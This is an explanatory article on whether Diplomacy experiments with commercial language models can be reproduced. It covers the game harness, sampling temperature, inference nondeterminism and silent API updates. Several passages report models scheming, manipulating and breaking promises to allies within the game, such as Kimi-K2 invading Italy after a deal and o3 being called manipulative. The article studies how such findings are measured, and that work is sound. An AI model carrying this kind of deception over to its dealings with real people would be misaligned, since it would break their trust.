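# Reproducibility of free-form Diplomacy experiments with commercial language models

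## How a Diplomacy experiment with language models works

In Allan Calhamer's board game Diplomacy, seven players control the great powers of Europe in 1901 and negotiate, form alliances and fight for territory. Researchers and companies now have commercial language models play it against one another. A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. The experimenters measure how well each model plays and check whether its moves match the promises in its messages.

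Public accounts of the results often describe the models' character. In June 2025 the media company Every launched a version of the game for language models. In the launch article, *AI Diplomacy*, the developer described OpenAI's o3 as scheming and manipulating other models, and said Anthropic's Claude often chose peace over victory. Whether another team, or the same team a month later, would find the same thing depends on every part of the experiment, from the rules of the board game to the software that turns a model's reply into a move.

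### The game

Each player controls one country, or seat: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 34 supply centres, and a seat may keep one unit, an army or a fleet, for each centre it owns. Russia starts with four centres and four units, and the other seats start with three of each. The first player to own 18 centres, a majority, wins. A game can also end in a draw or at a turn limit (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, 2022).

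A game year has two movement phases, Spring and Fall. Before each phase, the players negotiate, then secretly write one order for each of their units. All orders take effect at the same time. A unit can hold its place, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit, and a fleet at sea can convoy an army across the water. Units that lose their province then retreat, and after the Fall moves the players add or remove units to match the number of centres they own.

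The outcome of a fight depends on each side's strength. Every unit has a strength of 1, and each valid support adds 1. Suppose an Italian army in Venice attacks an Austrian fleet in Trieste. Without support, the two sides are equal, so the attack fails and both units stay where they are. Turkey has an army in Serbia, next to Trieste, and has promised to support Italy. If Turkey keeps the promise, Italy attacks with strength 2 and drives the fleet out. If Turkey orders something else, the attack fails. Turkey can also support the Austrian fleet, which raises its defence to 2. Italy learns what Turkey ordered only when the orders are revealed.

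Much of the negotiation in Diplomacy is about support, because a player who needs outside help to take a defended province has to ask for it. The talks are private and non-binding, so long-term trust can be critical to success, according to *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025). Players in full-press Diplomacy can send free-form private and public messages before each set of orders, while those in no-press Diplomacy send none.

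Diplomacy has no dice or shuffled cards. Every game begins from the same position, and the same orders in the same position always produce the same new position. Any difference between two games therefore comes from the players' orders or from how the software around the players handled them. Researchers don't have to separate the players' choices from luck, as they would in poker, but games played by language models still vary a great deal.

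### One phase, step by step

To play Diplomacy, a language model needs a harness, a program that turns the board into text, calls the models, parses their replies and passes their orders to the game engine. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes such a harness and includes its main prompts. A revised version with the same title appeared at the AAAI conference (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026).

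The harness reaches a commercial model through an application programming interface (API). It sends a request containing the model's name, some settings and the prompt, and receives text in return. The model runs on the provider's computers, and the researcher has no copy of it. Usually the model retains nothing from one call to the next, so each prompt must include all the information about the game that the model needs.

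At the start of each phase, the harness takes the position from an open-source game engine and describes it in words. For an Italian army in Venice, for example, the description lists the neighbouring provinces, the nearest foreign units and the path to each, and the nearest supply centres that Italy does not own. The harness adds the legal orders, the moves from earlier phases, the player's current goals, its ratings of the other players, and recent entries from its private diary.

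The experiment's success depends on the form of this description. Duffy (2025), in *How We Made AI Diplomacy Work*, recalls that the first version gave the models long tables of territories, units and possible moves. Games froze, and the models made random moves, many of them illegal. The team then rewrote the position as plain text and added the ratings and diaries.

A short standing instruction accompanies the board text. It names the country, sets the goal of 18 supply centres and advises the model to "expand aggressively" and avoid passive holds. Duffy and colleagues call their baseline prompts minimal, and they are short, but they favour attack. Any finding about how aggressive or faithful a model is under these prompts therefore describes its behaviour after receiving this advice.

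The players negotiate next. The benchmark has three negotiation rounds, and in each one every model writes one or more messages to individual players or to everyone. The models write simultaneously, so a proposal can't be answered until the next round. Three rounds leave room for an offer, a reply and a confirmation. Other versions of the experiment follow the same sequence but set their own limits. Every's version allowed each player up to five messages per negotiation phase. In Softmax's *Cogplomacy*, a league for language-model players, all seven players also write simultaneously before each Spring and Fall movement.

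After the talks, each model writes a private summary. It records the outcome of the negotiation, updates its goals and rates every other player as enemy, unfriendly, neutral, friendly or ally, which the harness stores as a number from −2 to 2. It also states its plans for the coming orders, including the moves it has agreed to "and whether you intend to fulfil them". This wording can help a researcher tell a deliberate breach from a blunder. It also presents the model with the option of breaking an agreement in every phase, whereas a human player at a table would have to think of it unprompted.

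In the same prompt, Duffy and colleagues warn the model that it will not see the full negotiation log when it writes its orders, so its summary must record any agreements. But their printed context template for calls such as order writing has a slot for the round's messages. The code would settle which description is right, though a log of the text that the harness sent would be better. The difference matters for any study of promises, since a model that receives only its own summary can fail to keep a promise because it left the promise out.

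In the order call, the model must write its reasoning and then list its orders in a fixed format. The prompt lists the legal moves of the seat's own units and the supports they can give one another, but the model has to work out from the map which supports they can give to other countries' units. A promise of support is therefore harder to keep than a promise not to attack, even when the model plans to keep both.

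The harness then parses the reply. If the model takes longer than 30 seconds, returns text in the wrong format or gives an invalid order, the harness retries the request. If that fails too, it enters a hold for the unit or, during negotiation, sends no message. In the benchmark, the engine rejected between 6 and 14 per cent of orders. A hold in the final record may therefore be the model's choice, a replacement for an illegal attack or the result of a slow server, and readers cannot tell which from the record of moves alone. Once all orders are entered, the engine resolves them by the rules, and the new position becomes the text for the next phase.

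### How many calls a game takes

Each of these steps is a separate request to a model, and the game can take a different course at each one. The number of requests can be estimated from the published protocol. A game from Spring 1901 to Fall 1925 has 50 movement phases. With three negotiation rounds, one summary and one order call per seat, and no early eliminations, the total is as follows.

| Step | Calls per seat in a phase | Calls for seven seats | Calls over 50 phases |
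|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Negotiation, three rounds | 3 | 21 | 1,050 |
| Summary and ratings | 1 | 7 | 350 |
| Orders | 1 | 7 | 350 |
| Total | 5 | 35 | 1,750 |

The total is calculated from the protocol, and the code may make a different number of calls. In the conference version, Duffy and colleagues write that they ask for the relationship ratings after each negotiation round. If the harness makes a full summary call each time, a phase has 49 calls and a game has 2,450. Retries, diary entries, retreats and new units would add calls, while an early win or the loss of a seat would reduce them.

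On the lower count, the model under test makes about 250 calls in a game and its six opponents make about 1,500. Most of the text that shapes the game therefore comes from models that aren't being tested. A friendly reply from Germany in 1902 is included in France's summary and influences France's orders, which change the board that all seven models read in the next phase.

### The 20-game benchmark

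To compare models, Duffy and colleagues keep as much of the setup constant as they can. The model under test always plays France. All six opponents are copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral. Anyone can download its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Each tested model plays 20 full-press games with three negotiation rounds, the baseline prompts and a cap at the end of 1925.

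One number sums up a game:

Game score = last year alive + supply centres + win bonus

A seat's last year alive is the year it is eliminated or, if it survives, the final year of the game. The win bonus is the number of years between the win and the final year, and it is zero without a win. The published averages, between 29 and 41, imply that years count from 1900, so 1925 counts as 25. In a game whose final year is 1925, France scores 25 + 12 = 37 if it survives with 12 centres, 25 + 18 + 10 = 53 if it wins in 1915 with 18 centres, and 8 if it is eliminated in 1908.

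In the published ranking of twelve models, OpenAI's o3 had the highest average, 41.2, and Google's gemma-3-12b had the lowest, 29.4. If gemma-3-12b survived every game, it ended with four or five centres on average, slightly more than the three France starts with. The ranking covers models available in 2025 and does not show what their successors can do.

The score has some support as a measure of playing strength, since it correlates at 0.65 with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. But averaging the score hides how the games went. Twenty survivals with 16 centres each average 41, as do ten wins in 1915 combined with ten survivals with four centres each. The score also doesn't measure alliances. France gets the same score whether it stabbed every neighbour or kept every treaty, provided it ends with the same centres in the same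 year. For claims about betrayal, Duffy and colleagues use a separate analysis of messages and orders, with a second language model as judge and only eight games per tested model.

Keeping the set-up constant removes the variation that would come from changing seats and opponents, so 20 games give more precise results. It also limits those results to France playing against six copies of one small model. Duffy and colleagues acknowledge these limits, along with the 1925 cap and the three rounds of talk.

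### Cicero, an agent whose makers held the weights

Cicero, an agent that Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta presented in 2022, negotiated in Diplomacy before commercial language models did. They built it for this one game, fine-tuning a language model with 2.7 billion parameters on messages from more than 40,000 games between people. A separate planning module predicted what the other players would do and chose Cicero's moves. Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league, against 82 people by Meta's count. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than one game.

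Cicero was designed to link its messages to its moves. Its planning module passed the intended moves to the language model, which wrote messages to fit them. Cicero recomputed the plan whenever it sent or received a message, so an early message could still conflict with the final order. In the harness, the only link is a text summary that the model writes in one call and reads in another.

The other difference is who controls the model. Meta had Cicero's weights and could keep them unchanged indefinitely. It also released the code and let researchers apply for access to the model, so a team with those files can run the same agent years later. Researchers who use a commercial model through an API can only request it by name, and the provider decides which model runs under that name. Even Cicero's 40 games cannot be repeated exactly, though, because it played them with people, whose choices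 cannot be reproduced.

### Three kinds of reproducibility

People who ask whether a Diplomacy result is reproducible can mean three different things.

*Exact repetition* means reproducing every message, summary and order of the original game word for word. The engine is deterministic, so the same orders produce the same sequence of boards, but it is hard to get all seven models to write those orders again.

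*Statistical repetition* means that new games produce the same distribution of results as the original ones. The messages and wars differ, but over many games the average score, or the share of promises that a model breaks, is the same within the margin expected by chance.

A *robust conclusion* is a finding that still holds when the setup changes in reasonable ways, such as a different seat, different opponents, a reworded prompt or a different rule for deciding what counts as a broken promise.

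A result can pass one of these tests and fail another. Take the comparison between o3 and Kimi-K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In no-press games Duffy and colleagues found o3 ahead by 3.1 points, a gap that chance alone would seldom produce (p = 0.021). With messages the lead was 0.65 points, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.79). Both numbers might come out the same in a new set of games, and the sentence "o3 plays Diplomacy better than Kimi-K2" would still not be robust, because its support depends on whether the players may talk. (Whether the two gaps differ from each other is a further question, and neither p-value answers it.)

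In one game, Kimi-K2 played France and demanded that Italy, played by Devstral-Small, pull back its armies. Italy complied, and France invaded anyway in Spring 1908. In another game, Kimi-K2 played Turkey against o3 as Russia, gave up Constantinople in return for a ceasefire and was eliminated by the end of 1905. Duffy and colleagues read the two games as a sign that the model bullies weak opponents and submits to strong ones, and they argue that Turkey could still have defended its position. They may be right, but the seat, the opponent and the military situation all changed between the games, so the games don't establish which change explains the difference in behavior. Someone who read only the first game would form the opposite impression of the model's character from someone who read only the second.

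A sentence such as "model X betrays its allies" therefore needs a robust conclusion, because it specifies no seat, opponents or prompt, and readers will assume it holds across all of them. Statistical repetition has to come first, since a betrayal rate that changes from one batch of games to the next under the same conditions cannot support a broader claim. Exact repetition lets another team check that the code and records produce the published game, but it is not necessary here, because replaying one betrayal does not show how often the model betrays.

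More modest claims require less support. The claim "In this game Kimi-K2 invaded Italy after Italy had met its demands" requires only a complete record of the game. The claim "As France, against weak opponents and under the baseline prompts, Kimi-K2 broke about half of the promises that a judge model identified" requires statistical repetition. It is close to what Duffy and colleagues measured, which was a mean of 51.2 per cent over eight games.

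## Randomness in sampling and inference

The same prompt can produce different replies because the software that runs a language model normally draws each token at random, using the model's probabilities as weights. Researchers can reduce these differences with settings in the request, but they can't eliminate them on a commercial API because the model's arithmetic also varies slightly with the load on the provider's servers.

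### How scores become a move

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities, and the temperature T controls how strongly they favour the highest score:

Probability of option i = exp(sᵢ / T) ÷ [exp(s₁ / T) + exp(s₂ / T) + … + exp(sₙ / T)]

Here sᵢ is the score of option i, n is the number of options, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x.

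Suppose Turkey's army in Serbia can support its ally Italy, hold, or attack an Italian army in Albania, and each option is a single token, with invented scores of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the attack has a probability of about 1 in 11. At temperature 0.3, the software divides the scores by 0.3 before taking the exponentials, which become 786, 28 and 1. The probability of the attack falls to about 1 in 815.

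| Option | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Support Italy | 2 | 66.5% | 96.4% |
| Hold | 1 | 24.5% | 3.4% |
| Attack Italy | 0 | 9.0% | 0.1% |

At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the random draw and picks the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding.

A real order spans several tokens, and the harness prompts the model to write out its reasoning first. Temperature affects the sampling of every token in that reasoning. A different word early on can lead to a different order, even if one order has almost all the probability by the time the model writes it.

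Another setting, top-p, removes unlikely options before the draw. The software ranks the options by probability, keeps the smallest group whose total reaches p, and rescales their probabilities to add up to 100 per cent. In the example at temperature 1, support and hold together reach 91 per cent, so a top-p of 0.9 removes the attack, while 0.95 keeps it at 9 per cent. Two teams that both report "temperature 1" but use different top-p values could find that the same model sometimes attacks its ally in one experiment and never does in the other.

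The draw comes from a pseudorandom number generator, which calculates a sequence of random-looking numbers from a starting value called the seed. If the three options are laid end to end on a line from 0 to 1, then at temperature 1 support covers the line up to 0.665, hold covers it from there to 0.910, and the attack covers the rest. If the generator returns 0.93, Turkey attacks. The same seed will produce 0.93 again, and Turkey will attack again if the probabilities are also the same. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents vary between runs, list what else has to match: the model's weights, the text it receives, the decoding settings and the numerical environment. A change in the numerical environment can shift the boundary at 0.910 slightly, which can turn a hold into an attack if the draw is very close to the boundary.

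A seed should also differ from game to game. Twenty games with one seed and the same starting prompts would partly copy one another.

### Why temperature 0 still gives different replies

Greedy decoding often returns different text for the same prompt, even though it involves no random draw. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab, explains how the differences arise.

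Computers round most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4 from left to right gets 1,000, because it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 after each addition. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Language models often run in BF16, a 16-bit format that is only slightly more precise than this and stores 1.00012 as 1.

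The order of the additions depends on how the server divides the work. A server processes requests from many users together, in a batch, to use its chips efficiently. A kernel is a program that carries out one operation on the chip, such as multiplying two matrices. When the batch is large, the kernel can give each request's sum to a single processor core, which adds the numbers from beginning to end. When the batch is small, this would leave cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum into pieces, has several cores add them and combines the subtotals. This groups the same numbers differently, which changes the rounding.

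The kernel gives the same result every time it runs the same batch. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied one pair of matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU) and got bit-for-bit identical results. But researchers who use an API can't control the batch size, which changes from minute to minute with other users' traffic. The order of addition can also depend on how the server splits a long prompt and whether it has cached part of it from an earlier call. Both factors can affect Diplomacy prompts, which are long and repeat much of their text from one call to the next.

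These tiny changes usually have no effect because one token is well ahead of the others, but they matter when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from two answers to the same question. In one, "know" had a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" had 43.91 per cent. In the other, "have" led by 46.65 per cent to 46.64 per cent. Greedy decoding chose the more probable word each time, so the two answers diverged from that point.

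### How often replies differ

Thinking Machines Lab measured this by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and generating 1,000 tokens each time. The replies included 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City".

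Based on these counts, two full replies picked at random would match less than 8 per cent of the time. If the replies had stopped just after the 103rd token, two of them would have differed only about 1.6 per cent of the time. A short diplomatic message may therefore come back unchanged on most reruns, while a long piece of reasoning probably won't. The test used only one prompt and one model, though, and replies to a prompt with more near-ties would diverge earlier.

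The team then replaced the standard kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. For attention, which relates each token to the ones before it, they split each sum into pieces of a fixed size instead of a fixed number of pieces. A sum over 1,000 positions, for example, always splits into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical.

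Deterministic inference is slower. In a separate test with a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on one GPU, 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds after the team improved the attention kernel. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode, based on this work, for SGLang, a program for running models on one's own hardware.

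Yuan and colleagues measured variation in accuracy as well as text. They tested four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. One was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. In BF16, its accuracy on the 30 competition mathematics problems of AIME'24 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups. The standard deviation was 1.71 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't write out such working. In FP32, a 32-bit format, the reasoning model's accuracy on these problems did not vary.

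A variation of nine percentage points on 30 problems is a difference of fewer than three problems. The same reasoning model varied by only about one point on a set of 500 problems, so much of the nine-point variation comes from the small size of the test. A benchmark of 20 Diplomacy games is also small, so rounding may shift its average noticeably.

Reply length varied even more. On the AIME problems, the standard deviation of output length for a given problem averaged about 9,200 tokens for the reasoning model, compared with 211 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Diplomacy replies are probably shorter than these solutions, but a near-tie early in the reasoning could still make one long enough to miss the harness's 30-second limit. If the retry is also too slow, the army holds because of the timeout rather than the model's strategy.

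Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of addition to the timing of parallel threads on the chip. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation because the sum doesn't depend on which thread finishes first in the kernels that language models normally use. The 12 set-ups can't settle the dispute, since they differed in hardware and batch size and didn't include plain reruns. But the 1,000 identical replies are strong evidence for the batch explanation, at least for that model and software. The cause affects what a researcher should fix. Higher precision makes near-ties less likely to flip, and batch-invariant kernels prevent the order from changing.

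### What the providers offer

Researchers can use either remedy only on models they host themselves. With a commercial model, they are limited to the settings the provider accepts.

According to OpenAI's API guide *Advanced usage*, Chat Completions replies are non-deterministic by default. OpenAI promises "(mostly) deterministic outputs" to users who send the same whole number as the seed each time and keep the prompt and all other settings the same. Each reply also includes a system fingerprint, a code for the configuration that produced it, which lets users notice some changes on OpenAI's side. In its notes on the seed parameter, OpenAI adds that there is still a small chance of different replies when the seed, settings and fingerprint all match.

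Other companies are about as cautious. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, offers the seed as a preview feature without a guarantee. It also warns that raising the limit on reply length generally makes replies less deterministic, which fits the pattern in the Feynman test. OpenRouter passes requests to many providers and was one of the companies that gave Duffy and colleagues free API credits. It accepts a seed but doesn't guarantee the result for some models.

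It is less clear which models accept these settings. OpenAI's API reference, *Create chat completion*, notes that parameter support can differ by model. The *Advanced usage* guide doesn't list the models that accept a seed, and its examples still use gpt-3.5-turbo. In the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, one user reports seeing the seed marked as deprecated in OpenAI's Chat Completions and finding no such setting in Responses, the interface OpenAI recommends for new projects.

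Before the games begin, a team should send each model a test request with a temperature and a seed, and save the response. An API may accept a setting but ignore it, so it also helps to repeat one prompt several times at temperature 0 and at temperature 1 and compare how much the replies vary. This check matters most for reasoning models, because their long replies give near-ties between tokens more chances to resolve differently. If one model in a comparison doesn't accept a temperature setting, running the others at 0 puts them under different conditions.

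Even a perfect seed would remove only some of the variation between runs of a game. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a seed can't prevent an API timeout or control the hidden conditions on a provider's servers.

### From one token to a different game

Suppose a team reruns a full game at temperature 0 and each call has a 1 per cent chance of returning different text for the same prompt. If the calls are independent, the first difference comes on average at call 100 (1 ÷ 0.01). The published protocol's lower count is 35 calls per phase, which puts call 100 in the third movement phase, Spring 1902. The chance that all 1,750 calls in the game match is 0.99 to the power of 1,750, or about 2 in 100 million.

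| Calls that differ on a rerun | Expected position of the first difference | Chance that all 1,750 calls match |
|---:|---|---:|
| 1% | Call 100, Spring 1902 | 0.000002% |
| 0.1% | Call 1,000, Spring 1915 | 17% |
| 0.04% | Call 2,500, after the end of the game | 50% |

For an even chance of repeating the game exactly, no more than about one call in 2,500 could return a different reply. The Feynman test suggests that this is unrealistic for a model on ordinary servers. In that test, replies differed 1.6 per cent of the time after 103 tokens and more than 92 per cent of the time after 1,000. If replies to Diplomacy calls varied as much as the full Feynman replies, the first difference would come in the first or second call of the game.

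Real calls aren't independent either. The seven requests of a negotiation round can reach the servers during the same busy period, and long order calls will differ more often than short messages. These effects change the exact figures, but a full repeat would be likely only if calls differed much less often.

A team could make an exact repeat more likely by hosting the opponents itself. The six copies of Devstral-Small make about 1,500 of the benchmark's calls, and because the model's weights are public, the team could run them with batch-invariant kernels. Only the 250 calls to the commercial model could then differ between runs. If each of those calls has a 1 per cent chance of differing, the chance of an exact repeat rises to about 8 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent it rises to 78 per cent.

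The calculation stops at the first difference because the later prompts no longer match. For example, a rounding error might lead Turkey to tell Italy "I should be able to support you" in one run and "I will support you" in the other. After the weaker promise, Italy's summary would rate Turkey as neutral instead of friendly, and Italy would hold in Venice instead of attacking Trieste. Austria would then keep the supply centre and the unit that goes with it. In the next phase, the models would choose differently because they have different information.

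Many differences in wording will never change the orders. "Queens, New York" and "New York City" mean much the same, and a model may write the same orders after two differently worded messages. To see how far a rerun has diverged from the original, researchers can record the phase of the first different order as well as the first different word.

Rounding also doesn't rule out reproducing statistical results. It can tip a near-tie towards loyalty as easily as towards betrayal, so the average over many games may stay the same even though no two games are the same.

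### Does a low temperature make a result more credible?

Some researchers choose a low temperature to get steadier play. Guan and colleagues, for instance, used 0.3 for Richelieu, a 2024 Diplomacy agent that improves through self-play. Duffy and colleagues used 0.1 for the judge models that labelled promises, but their account of the benchmark gives no temperature for the players. The conference version links to the code and game data, which may contain the setting. If the harness sent no temperature, each provider's default applied, and the twelve ranked models may have played at different temperatures.

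If a low temperature makes results vary less from game to game, the same number of games gives a smaller margin of error. A low temperature is also usually desirable for a judge model, which should give the same message the same label each time.

For a player, though, the temperature setting can change the behaviour under study. In the Serbian example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.3 cut the probability of attacking an ally from 9 per cent to 0.1 per cent. If the same three scores recurred in each of the 50 movement phases, Turkey would attack Italy at least once in 99 per cent of games at temperature 1, but in only 6 per cent at 0.3. Researchers who tested the model at 0.3 would probably call it a loyal ally, although people who used it at temperature 1 would see it attack its ally in almost every game.

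A low temperature can also exaggerate the difference between two models. Suppose each must choose between supporting an ally and attacking it. Model A scores the attack 0.2 higher than the support, and model B scores it 0.2 lower. At temperature 1, A attacks 55 per cent of the time and B 45 per cent. At 0.3 the figures are 66 and 34 per cent, and at 0, A always attacks and B never does. A would then look treacherous and B loyal because of a small difference in scores, and running more games at temperature 0 would make that finding look more certain without correcting it.

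If all seven seats play at temperature 0, the games are also less informative than their number suggests. Every game starts from the same position with the same prompts, so the models will write much the same opening messages until one of the servers resolves a near-tie between tokens differently. A narrow spread of results over 20 such games may simply reflect their similar openings.

For teams with enough computing power, Yuan and colleagues recommend random sampling over several runs and reporting the average with error bars. They suggest a single greedy run only in FP32, which users of commercial APIs normally can't select. This favours playing the main set of Diplomacy games at the temperature and top-p that users of the model normally get, and reporting both values. A smaller set at a second temperature would test whether the model that breaks more promises at one temperature also does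 so at the other.

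## Unannounced changes to the model behind the API

Playing many games averages out random draws and rounding errors only if the model stays the same throughout. Researchers who use a commercial API can't be sure it does, because the provider can make a silent update, a change in what the API serves without notice or a new model name. A batch of games may then mix two models under one label.

### What can change under one name

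A snapshot is a dated version of a model, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. An alias, such as gpt-4o, is a name that the provider can point at a new snapshot. Using the dated name keeps the snapshot from changing, but other parts of the service can still change.

| Change | What the experimenter sees | Does a dated name prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| The provider points an alias at a new snapshot | The same name, perhaps with a new style, more refusals or a different format | Yes |
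| The provider alters the serving software or numerical precision | Often nothing, sometimes garbled text or a new system fingerprint | No |
| The provider edits a hidden system prompt or safety filter | A new tone, shorter messages or more refusals | No |
| A routing service picks another host | Different speed or error rates | No, but fixing the host does |
| The provider retires the model | An error message, or replies from a replacement | No |

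*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) contrasts model APIs with ordinary software libraries. Programmers choose a library's version, test it and decide when to upgrade, but API providers update weights, safety policies and servers behind an unchanged address, so a user's program can start behaving differently even though the user hasn't changed it.

Duffy and colleagues give dated names for some models, including gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 and deepseek-r1-0528, but not for o3, grok-4 or gpt-4o, which was also their judge model. Their list includes two releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 6 May and 5 June 2025, but the persuasion results name only "Gemini-2.5-Pro", so anyone who wants to repeat those results has to find out which release produced them.

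### How much a new version can change behaviour

A model's behaviour can change substantially after its API alias moves to a new snapshot. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same questions. On 1,000 numbers, GPT-4's accuracy at telling primes from composites fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent. Its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4 because the June version had stopped writing out its working. On 1,506 opinion-poll questions, the share that GPT-4 answered fell from 97.6 to 22.1 per cent.

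Some answers differ even between two runs of the same snapshot, so Chen and colleagues also measured this variation. GPT-3.5's answers to 27 per cent of the opinion-poll questions changed between March and June. Two runs of the March version disagreed on 2.8 per cent of the questions, and two runs of the June version disagreed on 7.0 per cent. Most of the change therefore came from the new version rather than random sampling.

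The most useful result for a Diplomacy team is that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52 per cent in March to 10 per cent in June, because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Once Chen and colleagues removed this extra text, 70 per cent of the June programs ran, more than in March. If a model began to wrap its Diplomacy orders in extra text, the harness might be unable to parse them. The model's armies would then hold, and a judge model might count the missing support as a broken promise.

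The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected when many readers took the study as proof that GPT-4 had got worse. In Normal Tech's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, they argued that a model can have a capability and not display it in response to a particular prompt. They also found that the first version of the prime test contained only primes. According to TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023), the March model nearly always answered "prime" and the June model "composite", and the decline disappeared when the models were tested on 500 composite numbers.

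The later version of the study partly answers this objection by using 500 primes and 500 composites. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50 per cent on that set, which fits the June result but not the 84.0 per cent in March. The wider objection still holds. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) concluded that there was no evidence of lost capability and that slightly different prompts would elicit the same capability again.

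For Diplomacy, the objection limits claims about skill, since a team whose game score drops might restore it by rewording its prompts. But a change in behaviour is enough to invalidate a comparison of promise-breaking rates, because those rates describe behaviour under a given prompt. Chen and colleagues compared two dated snapshots, so their results are not evidence that a single snapshot changes over time.

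### Faults in the service around the model

A model's replies can change while its weights stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in its servers in August and September 2025. The first began on 5 August, when a routing error sent 0.8 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer prompts. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on 31 August.

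In a Diplomacy game with about 250 calls to the tested model, a rate of 0.8 per cent means two bad calls and 16 per cent means 40. These calls would have been spread unevenly across games because Anthropic's routing was "sticky": after one request had gone to a wrong server, the user's next ones were likely to go there too. One game might have had no poor replies and the next a long run of them.

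Another fault came from a compiler, the program that translates the model's code for the chip. It sometimes removed the most probable token before sampling. In the earlier example, Turkey's army in Serbia supported Italy with a probability of 66.5 per cent at temperature 1. If the software drops that option and rescales the others, the chance of an attack on the ally rises from 9 to 27 per cent. Researchers would then record the model as less faithful because of a compiler bug. Anthropic confirmed the fault for Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it for some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

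A dated model name would not have helped with any of this, and Anthropic's own evaluations did not help either, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users learned the dates late. On 9 September, the developer Simon Willison quoted a status notice that dated the Sonnet 4 fault from 5 August to 4 September (Willison, 2025). A team that finished its games in mid-August would have had no warning, so it is worth checking the provider's incident history again some weeks after the last game.

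The system prompt, hidden text that a company places before the user's own, can also change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents from 2025 in which Grok on the social network X ran with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third. These incidents concerned X, not the API, but *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that API providers also choose default system prompts and sampling settings, usually without documenting them. An added line about being cooperative could plausibly change how a model treats its allies in Diplomacy.

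### Other hosts and retired models

Several companies may offer the same open-weight model, and a routing service such as OpenRouter can send consecutive requests to different companies. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tested four of Meta's Llama models on nine companies' APIs in the summer of 2024, comparing their replies with those generated by running Meta's published weights. Of the 31 endpoints tested, each of them one model on one company's API, 11 gave detectably different text.

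Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from the published model about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. If a router switches halfway through an experiment from a host that closely matches the published model to one that differs this much, the team has in effect changed models. A team can avoid this by specifying one host in its requests and turning off automatic fallback to others, where the router allows it.

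Unofficial resellers add a further risk. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports that the replies one reseller sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both differed statistically from OpenAI's own.

A model's retirement is easy to notice if its old name returns an error, but some providers redirect the name to another model. In January 2026 Together AI redirected Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, which has twice as many parameters, and recorded the switch in its public changelog. A program that kept using the old name would still have received normal-looking replies, even though the name included a version number.

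Anyone who wants to rerun the 20-game benchmark should therefore look up each model in its provider's retirement list rather than rely on getting an answer from the API. Eight of the twelve ranked models, including Kimi-K2 and the Llama models, have downloadable weights, so a team can host them itself. The other four are o3, o4-mini, gpt-4.1-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Once OpenAI or Google withdraws one of these, nobody outside the company can play new games with it.

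### How often endpoints change

Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months in 2025. They recorded the log probabilities that the model gave to the leading options for the first token of its reply. These numbers fluctuate slightly from call to call, so the team flagged a change only when the difference between the averages of two neighbouring 24-call windows was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's usual difference.

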